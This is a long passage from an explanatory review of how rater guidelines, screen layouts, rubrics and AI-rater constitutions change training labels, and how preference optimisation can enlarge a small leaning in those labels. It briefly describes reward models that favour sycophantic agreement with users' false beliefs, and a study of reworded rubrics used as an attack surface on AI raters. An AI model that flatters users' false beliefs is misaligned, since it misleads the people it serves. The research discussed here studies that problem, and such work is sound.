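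This matters for guidelines like xAI's, which use rated sample answers to show what "be unbiased" means. If a company illustrated its fairness rule only with answers that were too harsh on women, raters could learn to look for harshness towards women and miss harshness towards men, even though the rule mentions neither. This probably affects people who write ideal answers for fine-tuning more than people who compare answers, because writers can copy an example's phrasing as well as its judgement.

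Parmar and colleagues measured how repeated patterns affect a trained model. They trained T5, a language model that produces text, only on questions that followed the instruction pattern. The smaller version of T5 had an average F1 of 55.9 on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on those without, while the larger version had 54.5 and 50.0. These averages exaggerate the benefit of size because the smaller version's average includes a dataset that the larger version's leaves out. Without that dataset, the relative drops are about 16% and 8%. When the training data also included questions without the pattern, the drops in the published averages shrank to 7% and 3%. For BART, another text-producing model, the drop in that setting was about 10% at both sizes, so the evidence that larger models resist such patterns is mixed.

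### Layout and question order

Labels can also shift when every rater reads the same definitions and examples. Kern and colleagues recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They all went through the same tutorial and could reopen the definitions at any time. The researchers varied only how the questions appeared on screen. They assigned each rater to one of five layouts and collected three labels per tweet in each layout.

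| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

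The share of hate speech labels was a quarter higher in the highest row than in the lowest. Showing both questions on one screen produced the fewest labels of either kind. Raters may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the categories together may have made them think more about the difference, but the design can't separate these explanations.

The order of the questions had a smaller effect. Raters found slightly more hate speech when that question came first, and noticeably less offensive language when they had already been through all their tweets once. Kern and colleagues suspect that raters were bored in the second round.

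An earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues summarise, found a much larger effect of question order. Its raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The same change moved the share by only 1.4 percentage points in Kern and colleagues' study. Putting both questions on one screen raised the share of tweets labelled as offensive language from about 35% to 40.0% in Beck and colleagues' data, but lowered it in Kern and colleagues'. A developer who redesigns a rating screen should expect the labels to change, but can't reliably predict from either study how much or, in some cases, in which direction.

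The order in which guidelines list items can also affect the data people produce. Hansen and Søgaard examined conversations about booking cinema tickets, collected with two guidelines that listed the film, the city and the cinema in different orders. The film came up first in 75% of conversations when the guideline put it before the city, and in 57% when the guideline put the city first. Hansen and Søgaard describe this as a clear influence, but the order of the other pairs hardly changed. The film preceded the cinema in 88% of conversations under one guideline and 86% under the other, and the city preceded the cinema in 90% and 92%. People seem to have followed the guideline's order only where they had no strong habit of their own.

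Kern and colleagues trained BERT models on the labels from each layout and compared their predictions for unseen tweets, using Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa. For hate speech, alpha was 0.75 to 0.84 between predictions from different layouts, compared with only 0.48 to 0.60 between the majority labels. Training therefore removed much of the disagreement in the data, but not all of it.

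Layout's share of the remainder is less certain. If each layout had taught its model a distinct standard, each model should have done best on test labels from its own layout, but this did not happen. The experiment also did not compare models trained on two batches of labels from the same layout. Such models would also disagree somewhat, because different people supplied the labels. The differences in label shares are well supported, but the evidence that layout by itself changes a model is weaker than the evidence about feature questions.

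Larger changes to a task may have larger effects. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) compared two ways of collecting labels for how one piece of text relates to the next, such as by cause or contrast. Classifiers generalised less well from one design to the other than from one domain of text to another.

### One guideline, different raters

A change of wording may also affect some raters more than others. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) had people from four demographic backgrounds mark the arguments in the same documents, using four different guidelines. The gap between the groups varied widely across guidelines. Differences in task complexity did not explain this variation, which the researchers attribute to group characteristics that sociologists had already described.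 Their dataset contains few documents but many labels for each.

The size of the gap between groups of raters therefore depends partly on the guideline. If a company finds that its male and female raters judge workplace disputes alike, it has shown this for only one version of its guideline, and rewriting a fairness rule could open a gap or close one. Changing the wording can also alter the effect of changing the mix of raters, and vice versa.

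The wording of instructions can also reduce a known bias. Röttger and colleagues cite research by Sap and colleagues showing that raters who are not Black are more likely to label African American English as toxic. Targeted prompts to raters reduced, but did not reliably eliminate, racial bias in hate speech labels, which made the labels fairer by the standard of equal treatment.

### Raters who contradict themselves

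People also give inconsistent labels when the guideline stays the same. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts that people rated for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

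Many of these swings cancel out in the average. For two prompts about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, yet the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor prompts, the average dropped from 79.6 to 64.7, so the wording lowered scores for the group as a whole. In a large dataset, only a shared shift like this remains, while individual swings mostly add noise, although they can still decide a label that comes from one person.

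Ghafouri and colleagues argue that rater inconsistency also shifts scores in one direction. They compared how much each rater's scores varied across prompts on one theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts the same person had rated. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. In simulated majority votes by five raters, they report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

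The 18.6% may combine two counts in the paper's appendix, 17 reversals when only consistent raters voted and 11 when only inconsistent raters did. If so, removing inconsistent raters produces only the 17 reversals, or about 11%. The measure of inconsistency is also debatable, because a rater who gives a mild question about self-harm a low score and a graphic request a high one varies a lot within the theme but may simply be paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering produces a better reward model, which they call an open question.

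If a company rewrites its harmlessness rule and starts screening out erratic raters in the same month, harm labels could rise even if every rater interprets the new rule the same way as the old one. To isolate the effect of the wording, the company would have to randomly assign raters from one pool to the two versions and use the same screening for both.

If a new fairness rule raised the share of disputes in which raters reject the blunt answer from 30% to 33%, a standard test would need about 3,800 independent labels under each version of the guidelines to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. When each person supplies dozens of labels, the labels are not independent, so the test needs more of them. If a team tries a new clause on a few hundred comparisons and sees no change, the clause could still have an effect of this size.

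### From small classifiers to chat models

In the experiments by Balagopalan and colleagues, the two sets of classifiers had the same architecture and training items and differed only in their labels. The harsher predictions therefore came from the labels, which differed because raters had answered different questions. This is direct evidence that instructions to raters can change a trained model's predictions. The closest counterpart to these classifiers in a chat model's training is the reward model.

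The classifiers learned from labels on single items, but a reward model usually learns from comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry formula, only the gap between the two answers' scores matters. If a new layout makes raters stricter about everything and lowers both scores by the same amount, as with some of the differences between Kern and colleagues' layouts, the reward model might not change. An instruction that counts against one answer more than the other does change the gap. For example, a question about negative portrayals of women lowers the score of the blunt answer but not the soft one. A guideline's effect on preference data therefore depends on whether it changes the relative standing of the two answers, and an experiment that counts violations item by item can overstate or understate that effect.

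Small classifiers are also weak evidence about the later stages of training. A classifier only sorts text, so it cannot hedge or lecture. The effect of a skewed reward model on an assistant's writing depends on how hard the developer optimises against that model and how much of the training data concerns fairness. The BERT model that Kern and colleagues used has about 110 million parameters and learned one narrow task from a few thousand tweets. A chat model is far larger and learns many tasks at once, which could weaken the effect of one clause in the guidelines.

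Most of the classifiers were also tested on the same kind of text they were trained on, such as tweets for classifiers trained on tweets. Hansen and Søgaard's Reddit test was an exception, and performance fell sharply. None of these results shows whether a standard a model learns from one kind of dispute would carry over to another.

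## How rubrics and constitutions change AI labels and the models trained on them

Bai and colleagues described their AI rater in enough detail to trace a single comparison from the principle to the label.

Suppose the comparison is between the blunt and the soft answer to the two colleagues. A script first picks one of the constitution's 16 principles at random. Under one of them, the better answer is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The script then assembles a prompt from a few worked examples, the conversation, the principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B), and ends it with the unfinished line "The answer is:". It reads how probable the rater finds each option as the continuation, so the rater doesn't have to write a verdict. If the blunt answer gets 0.15 and the soft one 0.45, the script rescales them to add up to one, and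 the label becomes a 75% preference for the soft answer.

The reward model learns to match that percentage instead of a bare choice. If $p$ is the preference for the soft answer and $\Delta$ is its lead in score, training minimises

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big),$$

which is lowest at $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A preference of 75% therefore calls for a lead of about 1.1 points. A hard label would treat the same comparison as 100%, and for a single pair no finite lead is ever enough. Bai and colleagues got much better results with the percentages.

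Percentages are less useful when the rater reasons in writing before it answers. The written reasoning usually settles the verdict, so the probabilities come out close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues restricted them to between 40% and 60%, because otherwise the trained models gave more extreme answers. This cap limits the target gap between the two responses' scores to about 0.4 points for any one comparison. It also gives the same label whether the rater is nearly certain or leans 60–40.

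When a principle is drawn at random for each comparison, each principle affects only a small share of the labels. With 16 principles and 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, each principle governed about 11,400 labels, so rewriting one would have left the other 94% unchanged. Many of the principles overlapped, so even in those 11,400 comparisons the old and new wording might mostly have led to the same choice. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers and thought the model's behaviour improved, but they reported no measurement.

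### Labels that shift without a change of wording

A developer needs to know how much labels vary for other reasons before attributing a change in them to a new clause. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 3,000 tweets that people had labelled in Kern and colleagues' layout experiment. They kept the definitions of hate speech and offensive language fixed, but varied whether a model judged both in one request (and in which order) or in two, whether it saw tweets singly or six at a time, and whether it also had to state its confidence. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each of the 12 resulting designs, any of which a developer might reasonably choose.

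Repeating a labelling design gave nearly the same labels, with a median kappa of 0.91. Changing the design lowered agreement to 0.76, even with the same model and tweets. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Much of this variation came from the choice of model, with GPT-5.4 averaging 18.6% and GPT-4o-mini 39.8%. Showing six tweets at a time lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. The same change raised the share labelled as hate speech in three models and lowered it in four.

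With 3,000 tweets, the usual margin of error for the share of hate speech is about 1.7 points either way. The margin grew to 17.7 points when Reiter and colleagues included the choice of model and design. Labelling more tweets wouldn't shrink this larger margin much, since very little of it is sampling error.

The models were also more sensitive to the design than people were. The share of hate speech labels had a standard deviation of 5.1 points across the six designs without a confidence question, compared with 2.7 points across the five layouts that people used. This comparison is rough because the two sets of designs weren't identical. The effects can also go in opposite directions, which is a problem for a company that tests its guidelines on human raters first. Putting both questions together had made people label fewer tweets offensive, but it made the models label up to 2.7 points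 more of them offensive.

A new fairness clause that shifted labels by three points would therefore have a smaller effect than showing the rater six items at once. Comparisons of two answers may be steadier than these single labels, as with human raters. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that AI raters using a rubric tend to favour scores at particular positions in its list of options, though averaging over a few random orders removes most of the error for most models. According to *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a rater's verdict on one criterion can also depend on which other criteria it judges at the same time. Adding a fairness criterion could therefore change the accuracy scores even if the accuracy criterion stayed the same.

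### Whether AI raters follow the definitions they receive

Reiter and colleagues kept the definitions fixed, so their results can't show whether the models were using them. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by attaching definitions to the wrong labels in three codebooks for political texts. In the codebook on protests in the United States, for instance, the definition of a rally might appear under the label "march". A model that follows the codebook should then answer "march" when it reads about a rally, while a model that relies on what it already associates with the label names should still answer "rally".

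The table gives the results for Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, averaged over ten such rearrangements.

| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| News reports of US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% |

In a smaller test with one rearrangement, Llama-3.3-70B, which is about ten times larger, followed the new definitions for about a quarter of the documents in the first two sets and for none of the manifesto sentences. When Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on the original human labels, the share of answers that kept the original label rose by 5 to 29 percentage points, while adherence to the new definitions mostly stayed flat or fell. A company that fine-tunes an AI rater on existing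 labels and then rewrites the rubric could therefore keep getting labels that follow the old rubric.

Worked examples had more influence. When the researchers relabelled the examples in the prompt to match the rearranged definitions, F1 scores under the new scheme rose by between 0.11 and 0.40. Mistral's score on the protest reports rose from 0.22 to 0.57.

This is a harsh test. A sensible reader who found the definition of a rally under "march" might assume a clerical error, and no company defines fairness as its opposite. A rater comparing two answers also replies (A) or (B), and those letters carry no associations. But the principle itself contains words like "fair" and "harmful", whose associations could still influence the rater. For example, Apple's 2024 guidelines for human raters counted a reluctance to embrace diversity as intolerance. An AI rater given that definition might fall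 back on the everyday meaning of the word and pass an answer that the definition rules out. The models tested are well behind the current best ones, which may do better, so the result is a reason to test a rater on cases where the guideline departs from ordinary usage, and to give it examples of them.

Another way to measure a rubric's influence is to remove it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked answers to medical questions, once with five explicit criteria and once on overall quality alone. The two conditions agreed on which of two answers was better 91.5% of the time, but they produced the same complete ranking of eight answers only 16.1% of the time, because the criteria mostly reordered answers that were already close in quality. If this holds outside medicine, a fairness rule will rarely make a bad answer beat a good one, and will mostly affect pairs that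 are close in quality. The blunt and the soft answer are probably such a pair, if both are fluent and polite.

A rubric is also most likely to leave the decision open when two answers are close. If it lists accuracy and kindness without ranking them, a rater can follow it and choose either a blunt answer that is more accurate or a soft one that is kinder. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested AI judges on such conflicts under a rule that an answer could win only if no criterion favoured the other. The judges sometimes named a winner anyway. In all 577 cases where they did so and kept their choice after the answers swapped positions, they had picked the answer that met more criteria, although the instructions banned that tiebreak. With ordinary text and no stated priority, GPT-6.1 Sol failed to state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of conflicts, so a developer who reads the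 rater's explanations will miss some of the value judgements in the labels. Better reasoning helped the models apply a rule, but it can't determine which criterion should come first when the rubric doesn't specify this.

### Models trained on different constitutions

A few teams have gone on to train models on these labels. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) examined how much detail a constitution needs. They trained one reward model with principles aimed at particular traits, such as a stated desire for power, and another with principles that referred only to what was best for humanity. The general version was slightly worse at penalising the specific traits. Human raters judged an assistant trained with the general version to be almost as harmless as one trained with a constitution that named the usual harms.

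Detailed principles thus seem to add some control, but less than their length suggests. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of short principles, which is that the AI rater has to decide what is good for humanity. A rater told only to be fair would likewise have to choose between equal treatment and remedying disadvantage.

The cleanest comparison of two constitutions comes from *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. The researchers asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They kept the rules that had support in both of the opinion groups they found among the voters, and reworded them as instructions for an AI rater. They then trained one model on this public constitution and another on the one Anthropic was using for Claude,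 keeping everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seed.

About half the ideas in the two texts overlapped. The public text put more weight on the needs of people with disabilities and on impartiality, with principles such as choosing the answer that is "as unbiased and objective as possible". Anthropic's text also discouraged discrimination, but it contained more warnings about what to avoid.

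Huang and colleagues tested both models on the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ). Its questions ask, for example, which of two people did something wrong when the text doesn't say, and the score measures how far the answers follow stereotypes. The model trained on the public constitution was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large drop for disability. The two models performed equally well on mathematics and general knowledge. Neither leaned further left or right than the other on American politics, although the public model's answers were slightly less similar to those of every political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

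This is good evidence that a constitution can change how a trained model treats groups, but weaker evidence about the effect of any particular clause. The researchers suggest that the principle about disability explains the large drop in disability bias, which is plausible, but bias also fell in the other eight categories. They trained only one model per constitution, so the nine results aren't independent, and some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

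One of their sample exchanges, similar to the quarrel over the late report, begins with a complaint about a shopper with too many items in the express checkout line. The model with Anthropic's constitution declined to make "negative value judgments" about the shopper. The public model also withheld judgement, and added, "Let's give each other the benefit of the doubt". The replies differed in tone, but neither stated that the shopper had broken the rule.

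In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern using two ten-principle constitutions that language models had drafted from human data. For the first, the drafting model saw only which answers people preferred. For the second, it also saw their reasons and their general statements about how AI should behave, which mentioned fairness and safety far more often. The researchers trained a copy of Mistral-7B on each constitution.

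The two copies scored almost the same on BBQ, with bias scores of 0.061 and 0.063 on questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer. Their open-ended answers to 100 provocative prompts differed much more. The researchers coded these answers themselves and found harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of the first model's answers and 11% of the second's. They found discriminatory content in 6% and 0%, and arguments against discrimination in 19% and 29%. With 100 answers per model, the gap in harmful suggestions is far too large to be chance, but the gap in arguments against discrimination could be.

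The matching BBQ scores are weak evidence about whether either constitution taught restraint. When the text didn't give the answer, both models were right less than 8% of the time because they nearly always picked a person instead of saying the answer was unknown. Multiple-choice benchmarks can also miss differences in what models write, so it would help to collect full written answers about disputes when testing for side-taking.

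### Which principles a trained model follows

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 185 principles and had a small model, Llama-3-8B, apply each one separately to 1,800 pairs of answers for which they knew the human choice. The model's choice matched the human one 57.8% of the time on average, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

Positively framed principles, about what an answer should contain, matched human preferences better than negative ones, about what it should avoid, with an odds ratio of 1.27. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe this as being 27% more likely to match human preferences, but the 27% increase is in the odds, not the probability. If a negative principle matches human preferences 55% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.27 means a positive one matches them about 61% of the time. Principles about traits ("be reliable") did slightly worse than principles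 about behaviour ("give a reliable answer"), with an odds ratio of 0.95, or a difference of roughly one percentage point.

Neither figure isolates the effect of wording, because the researchers compared positive and negative principles that also differ in subject. A test of framing would word one rule both ways, such as "judge both colleagues by the same standard" and "avoid judging the colleagues by different standards", and apply both versions to the same pairs.

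They then fine-tuned two models on about 11,000 conversations, one with 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution and the other with 15 of them. For each of the 58 principles, an AI judge compared the trained models' answers to 300 prompts with those of the model before training. A win rate above 50% means training made the answers fit that principle better.

The pattern from the labelling stage reversed. Eight of the ten principles with the highest win rates were negatively framed, and eight of the ten with the lowest were positively framed. The principle of avoiding aggression had a win rate of 63%. Two principles about equality were among the lowest ten, the negatively framed "Equality Respect" at 35% and the positively framed "Universal Equality Rights" at 29%. By this measure, answers fitted these two principles worse after training with a constitution that contained them.

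Shortening the constitution to 15 principles didn't fix this. "Universal Equality Rights" made up a much larger share of the shorter version, yet its win rate was 25%, compared with 29% before, and the difference could be noise. The training conversations may be part of the reason, because they were about harmful requests. A model can follow a rule against aggression by refusing such a request, but refusing does little for equal rights. The judge was also another copy of Llama-3-8B, which had agreed with human choices only slightly more often than chance. The exact win rates are therefore unreliable, but they still give reason not to assume that a model follows a fairness principle just because its constitution included it.

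### Constitutions used only as prompts

The word "constitution" sometimes refers to a system prompt, the instructions a finished model reads before it answers, rather than to something used in training. Yang, Huang and colleagues' *MedConstBench* (2026) uses the word this way. The study tested ten open-weight models on medical ethics questions under four conditions: no constitution, the American Medical Association's principles, World Health Organization guidance, and a short safety prompt. A panel of other models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on four ethical principles.

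Justice, the principle that covers fairness, was the most sensitive to the choice of text. On clinical dilemmas, the WHO guidance raised the average justice score from 1.36 to 1.53. It raised Yi-1.5-34B's score from 1.36 to 1.70 but lowered Llama-3-8B's from 1.30 to 1.04.

Yang and colleagues didn't train any models, so their results don't show how any of these texts would work as a training guideline. The results may still be relevant to raters, since an AI rater is usually also a model that reads principles in a prompt. If models differ this much when they answer, two raters could plausibly interpret the same fairness rule differently when they judge. The justice scores are also hard to interpret as evidence about overcompensation, because the criteria include both avoiding bias based on group characteristics and attending to vulnerable groups. A higher score could reflect equal treatment,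 extra concern for some patients, or both.

### Changes of wording and changes of the whole text

Developers usually check a rubric by measuring how often the AI rater agrees with human choices on a benchmark. Very different rubrics can pass this check. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes two constitutions that language models inferred from the same human choices. One stressed empathy and relationships, and the other stressed practical advice and keeping a conversation moving. Their labels matched human choices on 65.7% and 66.0% of test comparisons. Two such raters could disagree with each other on up to 68% of the pairs if they never made mistakes on the same pair.

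Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, found that a reworded rubric could maintain its agreement with a benchmark while making a rater less accurate on other material, by up to 27.9% for harmlessness. The changes in the labels carried over to models trained on them.

The studies differ in what they varied, and only some of them trained models on AI labels.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Trained models on the AI labels |
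|---|---|---|
| Reiter and colleagues | Question order, grouping and a request for confidence, with fixed definitions | No |
| Mishra and colleagues | Which definition went with which label | No |
| Kundu and colleagues | General or specific principles | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | The whole constitution | Yes |
| Bell and colleagues | The whole constitution | Yes |
| Kyrychenko and colleagues | Which principles the constitution contained | Yes |
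| Yang and colleagues | The whole system prompt | No |
| Ding and colleagues | The text of the rubric, with the same rater and answers | Yes |

Only Ding and colleagues varied just the wording of a rubric and followed the change into trained models. Their rubrics concerned helpfulness and harmlessness in general, so it remains an inference that a single fairness clause would affect a model's behaviour. This inference is reasonable because Huang and colleagues changed a model's bias scores by changing only its constitution. The size of one clause's effect is much harder to estimate, and the failure of the equality principles in Kyrychenko and colleagues' models suggests that even its direction needs checking.

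## How training enlarges a leaning in the labels

A fairness clause may move raters only a little, say from choosing the soft answer 50% of the time to 60%. The trained model can give that answer much more often than the raters chose it, because preference optimisation pushes the model towards the higher-scoring answer instead of copying the raters' proportions.

### From 60% to 98%

Suppose raters compare many pairs of answers that are equally good, except that one favours group A. In the case of the two colleagues, group A could be women and the favourable answer the soft one about the woman who sent her figures late. If raters choose the favourable answer in 60% of the pairs, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a lead in score of

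$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.405.$$

The developer then trains the model on these scores, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving the starting model. The best solution, for which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof, is the starting model reweighted by the scores:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

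where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For the favourable answer $y_A$ and its rival $y_B$, the odds are therefore

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_A)}{\pi^*(y_B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_B)} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the starting model gives both answers equally often and $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the favourable one 60% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of that answer by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and its share rises to about 98%.

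*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers usually set the penalty weight $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. In the paper's example, a model trained at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the answer preferred by an 80% majority 99.9999% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that with no penalty, the best model always gives the higher-scoring answer, so it would always give the majority's answer even if the majority were only 51%.

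The starting odds matter too. The table shows how often the trained model would give the favourable answer when 60% of raters prefer it.

| Strength of the penalty | Starting share 50% | Starting share 10% | Starting share 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 60% | 14% | 1.5% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 69% | 20% | 2.2% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 98% | 86% | 37% |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% |

With a strong penalty, a model that starts out heavily favouring one answer continues to favour it, whatever the raters prefer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) reports such cases in experiments with two small models. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, likewise conclude that training hardly shifts a model that is already confident. The bottom row suggests that when the penalty is weak, this is true only if the model is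 very confident.

Amplification also changes the result of a swap test. Suppose raters choose the soft answer 60% of the time when the late colleague is a woman and 40% when the late colleague is a man. If the model starts at even odds and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model gives the soft answer 98% of the time for the woman and 2% for the man. Training has widened the gap from 20 points in the labels to about 97 in the model's answers. But if raters choose the soft answer 80% of the time for the woman and 75% for the man, the trained model almost always gives it for both, and the gap disappears. Training enlarges the difference between groups most when raters favour the soft answer for one group and the other answer for the other group.

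Enlarging a majority can correct for rater error. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. Suppose 60% of raters favour one side of a dispute and the trained model follows them 98% of the time. If the majority read the dispute correctly and the other 40% were careless, the model is better than its raters. But the formula gives the same result if the 40% had a different and defensible view of fairness, and training has then removed that view from the model.

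Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty in two, so that a developer can control the variety of answers separately from the starting model's influence. One setting would reproduce the raters' 60–40 split exactly if the starting model had no influence. In their experiments, the models did best between that setting and the usual one, possibly because the labels were so noisy.

### Many answers instead of two

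A real model can write countless answers to one prompt, and answers of the same type can get different scores. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, but their mathematics applies to any trait an answer can have. They proved that training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting model's answers. A trait can meet this condition without having a high average score, because the exponential gives the few best-scoring answers much more weight than the rest.

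Suppose half of the starting model's answers side with the woman, and the other half all score 0. Of the answers that side with her, 99 in 100 score −0.1 and one in 100, perhaps an unusually warm and well-written one, scores 1. Siding with her therefore lowers the score on average. Yet at $\beta = 0.1$ the rare answer gets a weight of about 22,000, and the best model sides with her more than 99% of the time. A developer who checks only the average scores for the two kinds of answer would expect the model to side with her less often after training.

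Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreeing with the user above correcting them, and that this changed behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also worked out the smallest penalty on a trait, applied to the reward score, that stops the trait from becoming more common than it was in the starting model. A developer could in principle penalise uneven treatment in the same way, but would first need to be able to detect it reliably in a single answer.

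### Why real training may stop short

The 98% figure assumes ideal conditions. The reward model must have recovered the raters' 60–40 split exactly, which takes unlimited data, and the two answers must not differ in anything else that raters care about. The language model must also be able to give the answers in any proportion, and training must continue until it brings no further improvement.

Real runs last for a fixed number of steps, usually with small updates, and developers may stop early if the writing deteriorates. Reward models also miss some distinctions. If the blunt answer is clearer or more accurate, that advantage can outweigh 0.405 points. The formula therefore gives the direction of the pull and its possible size, but only experiments can show how far a particular method shifts the model.

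### Eleven mixtures of opinion

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured this directly. They took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and kept those on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they built eleven training sets with the same prompts. The share of examples favouring the first group's answer ranged across the sets from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points.

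They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along five paths, all starting with supervised fine-tuning. Some paths continued with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues that doesn't need a separate reward model. Others used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model samples several answers to a prompt (eight here) and training favours those that score above the group's average. The final stage used the uneven mixture, and earlier stages used a balanced one.

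If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model's top answer matches the first and the second group, the agreement score is $\mathrm{Agr} = n_1/(n_1+n_2)$. With a share $p$ of training examples favouring the first group, the amplification score is

$$\mathrm{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{Agr}(p) - p, & p > 0.5,\\ p - \mathrm{Agr}(p), & p < 0.5.\end{cases}$$

A positive score means the model leans further than its data. For instance, when 60% of the answers in its data were Democratic, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with Democrats on 72% of the questions after fine-tuning alone and on 75% when DPO followed. Its scores were therefore 12 and 15 points.

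The next table averages the published scores over the three models and three pairs of groups. It leaves out the mixtures of 0%, 50% and 100%. The highest possible average is 25 points.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
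| Fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

The high score for fine-tuning alone is surprising, since imitation should reproduce the mixture. The score is high partly because it counts only top answers, so a model that put exactly 60% probability on the Democratic answer to every question would score 100% for agreement. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell on every path, most of all for fine-tuning, but did not disappear. The ranking of the paths therefore depends partly on the measure.

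The two paths that ended in GRPO amplified least. Liu and colleagues suggest that when all eight sampled answers choose the same option, their scores are all close to the average, which leaves the model almost nothing to learn from. DPO makes a model very confident, so its answers hardly vary during a later GRPO stage. If this is right, the low score of 4.4 mostly reflects how little the last stage changed the model. The GRPO runs also had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so at the theoretical optimum the model would give the majority answer every time. The actual runs ended far from that optimum.

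Amplification persisted across random seeds and when Liu and colleagues added five times as many general-knowledge questions to the opinion data. It largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Their agreement scores then roughly followed the mixture in the training data, so the models still leaned, but no further than the data did.

A more serious caveat is that the models had apparently learned, in part, to prefer certain option numbers, since in most cases reversing the order of the answer options also reversed the mixture's effect. That preference wouldn't affect a written reply about a late report. Established tests of social bias, including BBQ, did not consistently detect the leanings, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss them.

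### What carried over to other questions

Liu and colleagues kept half of the survey questions out of training. The models still moved towards the group that dominated their data when answering these questions, mostly as the mixture went from 30% to 70%, with little change outside that range. The negative scores in the table mean only that the models moved less than the data did. A model trained on 90% Democratic answers that agreed with Democrats on 70% of the new questions would score −20 points and still clearly lean Democratic.

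This is some evidence for the last of the four links, from trained cases to new ones. But the new questions came from the same surveys and had the same multiple-choice format, so they were much more similar to the trained ones than a quarrel between a landlord and a tenant is to a quarrel between colleagues.

### Why balanced data may not undo a leaning

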